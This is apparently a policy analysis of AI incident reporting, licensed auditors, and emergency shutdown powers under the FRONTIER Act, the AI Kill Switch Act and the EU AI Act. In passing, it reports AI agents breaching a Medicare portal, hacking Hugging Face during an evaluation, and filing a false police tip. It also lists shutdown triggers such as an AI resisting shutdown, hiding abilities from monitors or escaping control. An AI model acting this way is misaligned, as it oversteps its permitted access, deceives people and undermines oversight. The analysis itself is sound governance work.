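Several incidents in 2026 tested whether companies would tell the people affected when no law required it. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026).

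These delays are evidence that voluntary disclosure is not enough, but the existing state laws might not have prevented them. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury in either case, so neither would have qualified as a loss of control under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The model in the Philadelphia case was also from Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, and may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents with models below that threshold but does not require it.

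The federal bill would come closer to covering the incident, since an agent that breaks into a government portal is a plausible case of loss of control. But OpenAI would have had to tell the US Commerce Department, not Australia. The Philadelphia police would not have been entitled to a report either, unless someone was in imminent danger. Reporting to the regulator helps the victim only if the regulator passes the information on, which the bill does not require.

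A deadline also can't help before a company notices the problem. Under both SB 53 and the bill, the reporting period starts when the company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. If Anthropic took most of the two months to find the false tip, a 72-hour rule would have saved little time, and better monitoring of the agents would have helped more.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face exposed the same gap in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, which was vetoed, told Pho that California should have kept the earlier bill.

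California could still act in other ways once OpenAI had disclosed the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed details of the company's model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November, he sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An opponent of new reporting duties could fairly point out that existing powers were enough to start a case, although prosecutors can only investigate incidents they know about.

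Critics also fear that reporting will lead to wider supervision, and the text of the federal bill partly supports this concern. The Under Secretary could issue regulations requiring more information in incident reports, and could order a very large developer to undergo a new outside assessment after an incident. A report about one stolen file could lead to an inspection of much of a company's safety work. That may be reasonable after a serious theft, but the bill's trigger is so broad that a trivial loss of control could have the same result.

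California is already considering a wider reporting duty. In November, the Governor released recommendations to expand incident reporting, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI had asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A wider duty would increase official power, as critics predicted, but it would respond to a gap that real incidents exposed, and the Legislature would have to vote to change the statutory trigger.

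A narrower amendment could close most of that gap by requiring a report whenever a company loses control of a model and the model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, if the model was large enough, the Medicare breach, but not the agent that deletes the wrong folder. It would probably miss the false tip to the Philadelphia police, since anyone can submit a tip through a public form.

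## Agency rules and independent audits

Officials learn from an incident report that one safeguard failed, but they usually can't tell whether the company's other safeguards are effective, so someone has to inspect them. Most recent proposals give this job to private auditors, but they differ on what the auditors should judge and how much say officials should have over them.

### Compliance and adequacy

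Suppose Aldergate's frontier AI framework promises two weeks of tests on each new model to see whether it can help someone design a pathogen. An auditor checking compliance would read the records to see whether Aldergate ran the tests for two weeks. An auditor judging adequacy would also have to decide whether two weeks is enough, whether these were the right tests, and whether Aldergate's safeguards can handle any dangers the tests revealed. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the difference to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has addressed the question, but judging whether the argument is sound takes much longer.

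Judging adequacy also gives the state more power than checking compliance. In a compliance audit, the state can only hold the company to a standard the company wrote itself. Judging adequacy requires a standard from outside the company, and whoever sets it can influence how long Aldergate tests its models, how it protects their weights and which ones it releases.

Compliance audits on their own create more legal risk for companies that make specific promises. A company that promises two weeks of testing is in breach if it stops after ten days, while a promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to break. SB 53 has this problem because it lets companies choose their own methods. This is probably the best argument for having someone evaluate the framework itself.

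The FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of check. A yearly audit of large developers would test compliance, and the auditor would need relevant expertise but not a licence. Very large developers would also hire IVOs to judge adequacy. King would place a developer in that top tier if it met either the revenue or the spending threshold, so that a company with huge spending but no sales would still be covered.

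### The FRONTIER Act step by step

The Under Secretary would first have to issue rules on frameworks, within 180 days of enactment. For most of the nine matters that a framework must cover, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the developer only to explain how it handles them, for example how it secures model weights. The Under Secretary could use the rules' "minimum requirements" to set how good the security must be. Aldergate would have to implement its framework as well as publish it, so anything the Under Secretary required in the framework would bind the company, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

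These rules would make it harder to distinguish checking compliance from judging adequacy. If they required every framework to include at least four weeks of pathogen testing, an auditor who checked for that would be enforcing the agency's view of what is adequate. This would be true even for large developers that never hire an IVO.

The schedule is tight because the Under Secretary would also have to use the same 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs and criteria for when a change to a model is big enough to require a new report. The public would have to be able to comment on all of them. Existing large developers' frameworks would be due a year after enactment, leaving the developers about six months to adapt. A new office could easily finish late or write rules that lack detail and leave more for the IVOs to decide.

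To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors, and how it would prescribe fixes. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No honest applicant could meet that test if it were read literally, since no benchmark can ensure that a model is safe enough. The Under Secretary would therefore have to accept something less, and would decide how much less with advice from expert panels.

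The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding, for example, that the IVO had lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. These rules would give IVOs a reason to be strict, and perhaps also to add unnecessary recommendations to their reports.

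Aldergate would choose an IVO from the licensed ones. At least every six months, the IVO would send an assessment to Aldergate and the Under Secretary at the same time. If the assessment arrived on 1 March, Aldergate would have until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing how it was responding to any recommended fixes. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate. By 31 March, Aldergate would have to send the Under Secretary a report that included this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. If the IVO later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had developed new abilities, it would have seven days to report that.

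Existing very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one that could take clients. The rules and applications would also take time, so the first assessments would probably come about two years after enactment.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to validate earlier findings, check on fixes or monitor a significant change in risk. Officials could use this power to get a second opinion if an IVO seemed too friendly with its client. But the bill doesn't limit the number of extra assessments or require the Under Secretary to publish reasons, so a hostile official could keep ordering them. Each would take time from Aldergate's safety staff, and refusing one could cost up to $1 million a day.

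If an IVO concluded that one of Aldergate's models fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order but would not have to issue one. The IVO could also refer violations of the verification rules to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had opted in.

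### Whether a company must fix what the auditor finds

The bill does not clearly require Aldergate to make the fixes that its IVO recommends. A very large developer would face penalties for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, ignoring the reporting steps or misrepresenting what it had done, but the bill lists no penalty for rejecting a recommendation or falling below the acceptable level of mitigation. Aldergate could reply that it disagreed and planned to do nothing. The IVO would then record that it considered this inadequate, and the government would have that record on file, which would embarrass Aldergate.

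An ambitious Under Secretary might find ways around this. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Because the phrase appears in the part on licensing IVOs, it most naturally refers to corrective action by an IVO, but the Under Secretary could try to apply it to developers. It might be easier to use the framework rules to require every framework to include a promise to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Aldergate would then have to keep that promise or pay the penalties for breaking its framework.

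Either reading would turn a private firm's advice into nearly a government command, without Congress voting on that point. This is a good example of the growth in official power that critics expect. Congress could prevent the problem by stating plainly whether recommendations are binding.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge adequacy by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The obvious method is to multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the harm it would do and compare the result with the expected benefits. The bill doesn't prescribe a method, so an assessor could also give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

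Suppose the main danger from Aldergate's new model is that it might help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. Valuing each life at $10 million, a round number near the figures US agencies use, puts the harm at $10 trillion. Four assessors might still reach different results.

| What the assessor counts as a benefit | Expected benefit | Chance of the pandemic | Expected loss | Acceptable? |
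| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything users gain from the model | $20 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion | Yes |
| Everything users gain from the model | $20 billion | 0.5% | $50 billion | No |
| Only the improvement on Aldergate's last model | $5 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion | No |
| Users' gains plus likely medical discoveries | $80 billion | 0.5% | $50 billion | Yes |

An assessor could defend any of these rows. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics that would show whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 200. Assessors could also disagree about whether to count all of a model's benefits or only its improvement on the previous model, since users would still have the old model if Aldergate held back the new one. Officials could settle some of these choices in advance by rule, such as the value of a life or the baseline for benefits, but assessors would still have to use their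 judgement to estimate the probability.

The test has another problem, largely unrelated to vagueness. In the first row, a $50 million safeguard that halved the chance of the pandemic would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, a hundred times its cost. The standard wouldn't require it, because the model already passes. The last row is even stranger, since a sufficiently useful model could carry a one-in-200 chance of killing a million people and still count as acceptable. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every precaution whose cost was reasonable for the risk it removed.

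This definition dates from the sponsors' June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), so they have had some time to reconsider it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline, takes a different approach. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Placing a model on the scale would still take judgement, but a company that knew its level could look up what it had to do. The outline would also put independent examiners inside the companies, as federal regulators do with big banks and nuclear plants. Checking would be more continuous, but the state would have a far larger role in setting safeguards than under the FRONTIER Act.

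### Illinois, the June draft and Anthropic's bill

Illinois would start sooner and with a simpler system, requiring yearly audits from 2028 under SB 315. These audits are the closest state parallel to the federal plan for IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has only told its officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible. A yearly audit is less burdensome than assessments every six months, but it could miss a model that a company releases and replaces between audits.

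The Illinois audits may never happen if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state audit requirements. If the bill became law in mid-2027, federal compliance audits would begin about a year later, but the first IVO assessments might not come until 2029.

Under the Great American AI Act, IVOs would have tested every large developer for both compliance and adequacy, twice a year and on demand. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have been the licensing official. DLA Piper notes that the transparency and audit provisions would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act reserves the stricter adequacy check for the very largest developers but has no expiry date.

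Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). AI policy specialists received the July bill more warmly. According to King, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the July bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The sponsors' announcement, reposted by Capitol Releases, quotes Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praising the bill's "strong auditing provisions".

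Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which takes the opposite approach to control over auditors. A version that leaked in October would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Officials could not reject an evaluator's methods in advance or threaten to revoke its licence, so they would have much less influence over its conclusions. But they also couldn't use licensing to keep out a firm that knew little about AI or always approved its clients. Safety advocates called the whole bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to any such law, so its proposal deserves some caution, but concern about officials controlling evaluators is reasonable whoever raises it.

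### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of private verification argue that government is badly placed to do this work itself. AI methods change faster than statutes or regulations, so detailed standards soon go out of date. King expects licensed verifiers to attract engineers from the major AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

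The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed the idea before the bill, in April 2023, under the name "regulatory markets". The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting them. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

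A private system could also limit overreach. Aldergate could replace an unreasonable IVO, but it can't replace a federal inspector. IVOs might use different methods, so one official's mistaken theory of AI risk would be less likely to become the rule for everyone. The IVO's staff, rather than a government department, would do most of the record review, though the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could get the unredacted assessment and supporting material on request.

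With IVOs, the government would need fewer inspectors but would still need some very good scientists. An official who doesn't understand how to test whether a model can help with bioweapons can't judge whether an IVO's tests are adequate. King himself wants Congress to spend heavily on CAISI so that it can supply measurement methods that the government and companies both trust. He would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

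### Auditors who depend on their clients

Only about five companies may be big enough to have to hire an IVO. If they all paid similar fees, an IVO that lost one of them would lose a fifth of the possible market. King argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is plausible, but developers might also consider a demanding verifier slow. Competition could therefore reward leniency, and nearly all the pressure to be rigorous would then have to come from the threat of losing a licence.

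The bill itself sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for compliance auditors than for IVOs. For the yearly compliance audit, it forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the result. Its section on IVOs contains neither ban, even though their work involves more judgement. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could include both bans, but an official friendly to developers might not. The bill also doesn't stop a developer from changing IVO after a bad assessment. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether IVOs were really independent and could recommend changes, but it couldn't make them itself.

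Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are hired affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and checked with repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. AI auditors face the same temptation to please a paying client, but similar changes might improve their audits less because an opinion about a model's risks is harder to check than a pollution reading.

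IVOs also need honest answers from employees, and an engineer who fears for her job may not tell an IVO that the company shortened its tests. The June draft protected workers from retaliation for reporting violations of AI law, but the July bill does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anyone could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect employees who did so.

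### Immunity and official influence

The FRONTIER Act would also shield IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. If an IVO assessed Aldergate's model carelessly and the model then contributed to a mass-casualty attack, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct had caused it. A power company whose equipment the model destroyed would have no claim against the IVO. The immunity would not extend to Aldergate.

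Some protection is sensible. A verification firm with a few hundred staff could not pay for a disaster costing billions of dollars, and insurers might refuse to cover it, so few firms might apply for licences without immunity. But the bill protects a grossly careless IVO as fully as one that made an honest mistake. Congress could instead allow claims for gross negligence and cap the damages, which would keep some financial pressure on IVOs without ruining them.

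The immunity also seems lopsided, because it covers claims for losses from a catastrophe, but Aldergate might still be able to sue an IVO over a mistaken negative assessment, for example for breach of contract. An IVO could then face more legal risk from failing a safe model than from passing a dangerous one.

The immunity clause also gives officials influence over the IVOs. An IVO can't be guilty of willful misconduct if it met its obligations and followed all applicable regulations, guidelines or "recommendations by the Under Secretary". Regulations have to go through public comment, but a recommendation might be a letter or a remark at a meeting. An IVO that ignored it would risk losing some of its legal protection, and would know that the same official could take away its licence.

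If the Under Secretary recommended that IVOs treat any public release of a model's weights as inadequately safe, companies that publish their weights would suffer and their closed competitors would benefit, even though no official had made a rule or ordered anyone to stop. Aldergate would also struggle to challenge the policy in court, because a private firm would make the immediate decision. The vague benefit-over-risk test adds to the problem. An official who assumed a 0.5 percent chance of a pandemic could find that an IVO using 0.1 percent had verified an unacceptable model, so IVOs would want to know the official's preferred numbers in advance.

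This objection is stronger than the general complaint that the state is too involved, because the steering would be hard to see. A simple partial remedy would be for Congress to limit the legal protection to IVOs that follow published regulations, and require the Under Secretary to publish any other advice to them.

### Trahan's November revisions

Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In her version, the government would assign evaluators to developers, and officials could order a company to fix deficiencies.

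If the government assigned evaluators, they could no longer win business by being lenient, which would deal with the worst of the client problem. But developers would also lose their protection against an unreasonable evaluator. An official who could pick the evaluator, approve its methods and revoke its licence would have great influence over the result. Drawing evaluators at random from a qualified pool, with exclusions for conflicts of interest, would take the choice away from both the company and the official.

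Corrective orders would let officials require a repair when a company ignores recommendations, without waiting until the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order. A company might much prefer spending a month improving its security to having its model suspended. Corrective orders would also make the wording of the adequacy standard matter much more. Under the July bill, Aldergate could publicly disagree with an assessor who put the chance of a pandemic at 0.5 percent. If a corrective order could rest on that estimate, Aldergate might have to rebuild its safeguards because of a number that nobody can check. An official using this power should therefore have to name the specific deficiency, show the evidence for it and let the company propose an equally effective alternative.

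## Orders to stop or restrict a model

A corrective order gives a company time to repair its safeguards. There may be no time for that if a model is already helping someone build a weapon, so most recent proposals would also let officials suspend or restrict a model immediately. Stopping a safe model takes it away from everyone who uses it, but waiting too long to stop a dangerous one may lead to an irreversible disaster.

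Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, works out the procedure in the most detail.

### An order against Aldergate, day by day

Suppose the bill has become law, and the Secretary of Commerce learns that users can get around the safeguards on Aldergate's best model and obtain real help with designing a pathogen. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the Secretary must first warn Aldergate and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip the warning, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer Aldergate a chance to fix the problem.

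| Date | Day | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | 0 | Aldergate receives the provisional order, which binds it immediately |
| 4 March | 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day for Aldergate to request a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | If Aldergate waited until then, last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and rule |
| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
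| 14 July | 135 | A final order issued at the last moment lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The two orders together could keep the model offline for about 135 days. The first 45 would rest on the preliminary determination and the other 90 on a single formal finding. After that, the Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on current facts.

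Aldergate could shorten the provisional order by requesting its hearing early, because the order lasts at most seven days after the Secretary rules. If the company asked on 3 March and the Secretary took the full 30 days to rule, the order would lapse on 9 April unless a final order had replaced it. The Secretary also has good reason to meet the deadline, because the Secretary can't issue a final order before ruling on a company's hearing request and, once the provisional order lapses, can't issue another like it without materially different facts.

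The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for one violation that lasted all 45 days. Aldergate takes in about $20 million a day, so if this model earned most of that, paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. But anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. The order also binds outsiders who know about it and help the company break it, which might include a cloud provider that kept running the model.

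### What the Secretary has to show

A final order needs a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. An emergency order must also describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If a repair would solve the problem, the order must describe the repair. At a hearing, the Secretary must give Aldergate all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.

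The Secretary must lift the order, in whole or in part, once Aldergate meets its conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. If the company applies to have it lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days and a report on all of them twice a year. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones.

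These duties would make it awkward to invent an emergency, because an official who wanted to punish Aldergate would have to put a false reason in writing, show the company the evidence for it and send the documents to four congressional committees.

The safeguards do less to prevent an honest mistake about whether a model is dangerous. A provisional order doesn't require a technical assessment. Before making a formal finding, the Secretary must prepare one, but only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods. Section 8 doesn't require anyone to publish such methods, so a Secretary who never did would never have to produce an assessment. Companies also wouldn't know how the department judges danger.

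The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. The Under Secretary may also have little expertise to draw on. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the July bill with the sponsors' June draft. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill does little more than define the Under Secretary's post.

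The legal test for an emergency is looser than the word suggests. A catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so a "present or impending" catastrophic risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be near. A model that might help someone make a pathogen within the next five years arguably presents such a risk today. A court could well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but it could usually rule only after a final order.

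The emergency test also leaves out a model's benefits. An IVO could find Aldergate's model acceptable because its benefits outweigh a small chance of a pandemic, and the Secretary could suspend it the next day because of that chance. It makes sense not to require a full cost-benefit study in an emergency. But if the Secretary can still ignore benefits at the first renewal, when the model has been offline for more than four months, the bill gives too little weight to users' losses.

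### Forty-five days without a judge

Judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, begins only with the final order. Until then, no court may review or pause the provisional order, except on a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. If Aldergate has any other complaint, such as that the Secretary misread a test result, it has to wait for the final order.

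Aldergate might never get a hearing in court. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on 15 April, there would be no final order to challenge, and the bill provides no other ordinary way for a judge to review the 45 days the order was in force. An official could therefore keep Aldergate's model off the market during a rival's launch and then let the order lapse. Congress would have the papers, and the ban on similar orders without new facts would make it hard to do this twice. Still, this looks like the most serious gap in section 8. Congress could close it by letting a court review any provisional order that lasts more than about a week.

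Once the Secretary issued a final order, Aldergate could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days and treat the case as urgent, but the order would stay in force during the case. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge mainly considers whether the official looked at the relevant evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, and can uphold an order without agreeing with its conclusion. Competent experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic can differ by a factor of five or more, so judges would probably uphold most carefully written orders.

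Unusually, the bill applies the same standard to temporarily pausing an order. Judges can ordinarily suspend an official decision while they consider a case if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm by waiting. Under section 8, the judge would first have to determine that the order was unlawful, which is most of what the case has to decide. Aldergate might sue on 16 April and not win until late June, when the order would have only a couple of weeks left.

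The company also couldn't disobey the final order and later defend itself by arguing that the order was wrong, because the bill bars courts from re-examining the order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. That rule is sensible in a real emergency, since a company that is sure its model is safe might be mistaken. But it makes early access to a court more important, because the company can't raise the issue later.

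### Models made from the suspended model

Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an emergency order suspending a model also covers any version that someone makes by changing the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. The order extends to any later model whose training relies "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

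Without such a rule, Aldergate could make a trivial change to its model, rename it and carry on. But companies often use a large model to write training examples for smaller ones. Suppose Aldergate had saved thousands of contract summaries from the suspended model and in May used them to train a small model for law firms. The order would probably cover the small model, even if it contained no information about pathogens. The Secretary would not have to find the small model dangerous. Aldergate could apply to have the order lifted for that model, and the Secretary should agree if it posed no imminent risk, but the model would be offline while the company waited for an answer.

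A better rule would automatically cover altered copies of the model, but would cover models trained on its outputs only if they had the same dangerous ability. Aldergate could show whether they had it by running the same tests that revealed the original problem.

The order would also do little about copies of the model that others already have. If Aldergate had published the weights in February, it would have to stop offering the model in March, but a stranger who had downloaded the weights could keep running them. Section 8 binds outsiders only if they know about the order and act together with the developer. An emergency order is therefore much more effective against a company that runs its model on its own servers than against one that has released the weights, and officials worried about an open model would have to act before its release.

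### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with Republican co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers AI systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to train at market prices, that their developers offer to customers, and that earned those developers at least $500 million in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year by regulation and, unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, could either broaden or narrow them.

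The main difference is in the trigger. The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The possibilities are:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
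- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A past event is easier to prove than a prediction, so companies would know more clearly when an order was possible. But the power would often become available too late. In the pathogen example, Homeland Security couldn't act on 1 March, because a model that answers dangerous questions hasn't necessarily done anything on the list. It might have to wait until ten people had died. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill.

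The list is also too broad in places. Three of the four kinds of incident do not require harm, so an agent deleting a log entry to hide a mistake might count as an incident. The bill deals with this by requiring any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders but has no such requirement at the outset.

The bill might not have covered much of the incident that made it newsworthy. Roll Call reported that Lieu introduced the bill days after OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, in what OpenAI described as an internal evaluation. Under the exclusion for testing, OpenAI could argue that everything the agent did was part of a structured test. Homeland Security could reply that the test ended when the agent escaped. The agent also ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, which would probably fall outside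 the bill's definitions because it had no customers or revenue.

A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The department would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final order. It could therefore get to a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But a shutdown order under Lieu's bill would have no expiry date, and Homeland Security would have no express duty to lift it. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $900 million over 45 days, though the department would first have to offer a hearing.

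Lieu's bill would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. This may be the bill's most useful requirement, because a company can't carry out a shutdown order without that ability, and none of the nine matters in a FRONTIER Act framework expressly includes it. Regulators would have to consider graduated measures, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version. A hospital that uses Aldergate's model to sort patient messages, for example, would much rather have last year's version than no model at all.

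### Blocking a model before release

Senate negotiators are considering giving the government power to block the release of models it judges unsafe. Stan, drawing on Reuters reporting from September, notes that a company could challenge the decision in federal court and that the extent of the power was still under discussion. No text had been published, so it was unclear what evidence an official would need or how long a block could last. Another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models before release.

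Acting before release has advantages. No hospital or business depends on the model yet, so a mistaken block delays a benefit but doesn't interrupt a service. A judge has more time to consider the evidence. Most importantly, if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, an order can work only before release.

A power to block unsafe models may turn into licensing, a requirement to get permission before release. If officials could block any model they hadn't finished testing, companies would wait for approval even though the law didn't require it, and a slow or understaffed agency could hold up the whole industry without issuing an order. A fixed testing period would help if the company could release the model at the end unless the government had found a specific danger.

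Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to show a court that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to The Next Web's article on the leaked text. Requiring a court's approval first gives a company the strongest protection against a mistaken or malicious official. The process can be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when someone shows that the harm is immediate and irreparable. But a judge would have to evaluate technical evidence, perhaps including secret intelligence, at short notice. A cautious judge might refuse to act until the evidence was stronger, which could take too long if the threat were a pathogen.

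The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". In their announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and the other sponsors did not say which official would decide to use this authority or how appeals would work. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text, so this is a good time to settle both points.

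| Proposal | Who decides | On what proof | How a company can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding, of imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing before the Secretary; district court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Determination that a listed incident has occurred | Reconsideration by the Secretary; appeals court within 60 days |
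| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, in a form still under discussion | Judgement that a model is unsafe | Challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | In court, before any block |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not named in the announcement | Serious and immediate danger | "Due process", without details |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" and the "emergency" that would allow a shutdown under California's November recommendations are "standards of judgment, not measurements". The criticism is fair, but Lieu's list shows how hard it is to do better, because a list of past events misses new dangers and covers trivial ones. Legislators might do better to keep a general standard and require the agency to publish examples of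 test results that would meet it, such as a model giving untrained people most of the steps for making a known pathogen. Officials could still act on something unexpected, but they would have to explain why it was as serious as the examples.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Commission doesn't have to wait for new legislation. Its powers over general-purpose models form a series of steps in the AI Act.

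Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

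A company that refuses a "request" under the AI Act to stop or restrict a model can face the same maximum fine as for failing to report an incident to the AI Office. For Aldergate, that is about $220 million, the same amount it would owe after disobeying an order under the FRONTIER Act for 22 days. The AI Act doesn't add a prison term. A very profitable company could conceivably treat one EU fine as a cost of doing business, though it would risk further action if it kept refusing.

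Under Article 93, the Commission can request extra safeguards only when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, but a restriction or recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires more evidence to request a better filter than to take the model off the market. EU courts also require official measures to be proportionate, so they would probably overturn a recall based on weak evidence. It would still be better for the Commission to commit publicly to applying the higher standard to restrictions and recalls.

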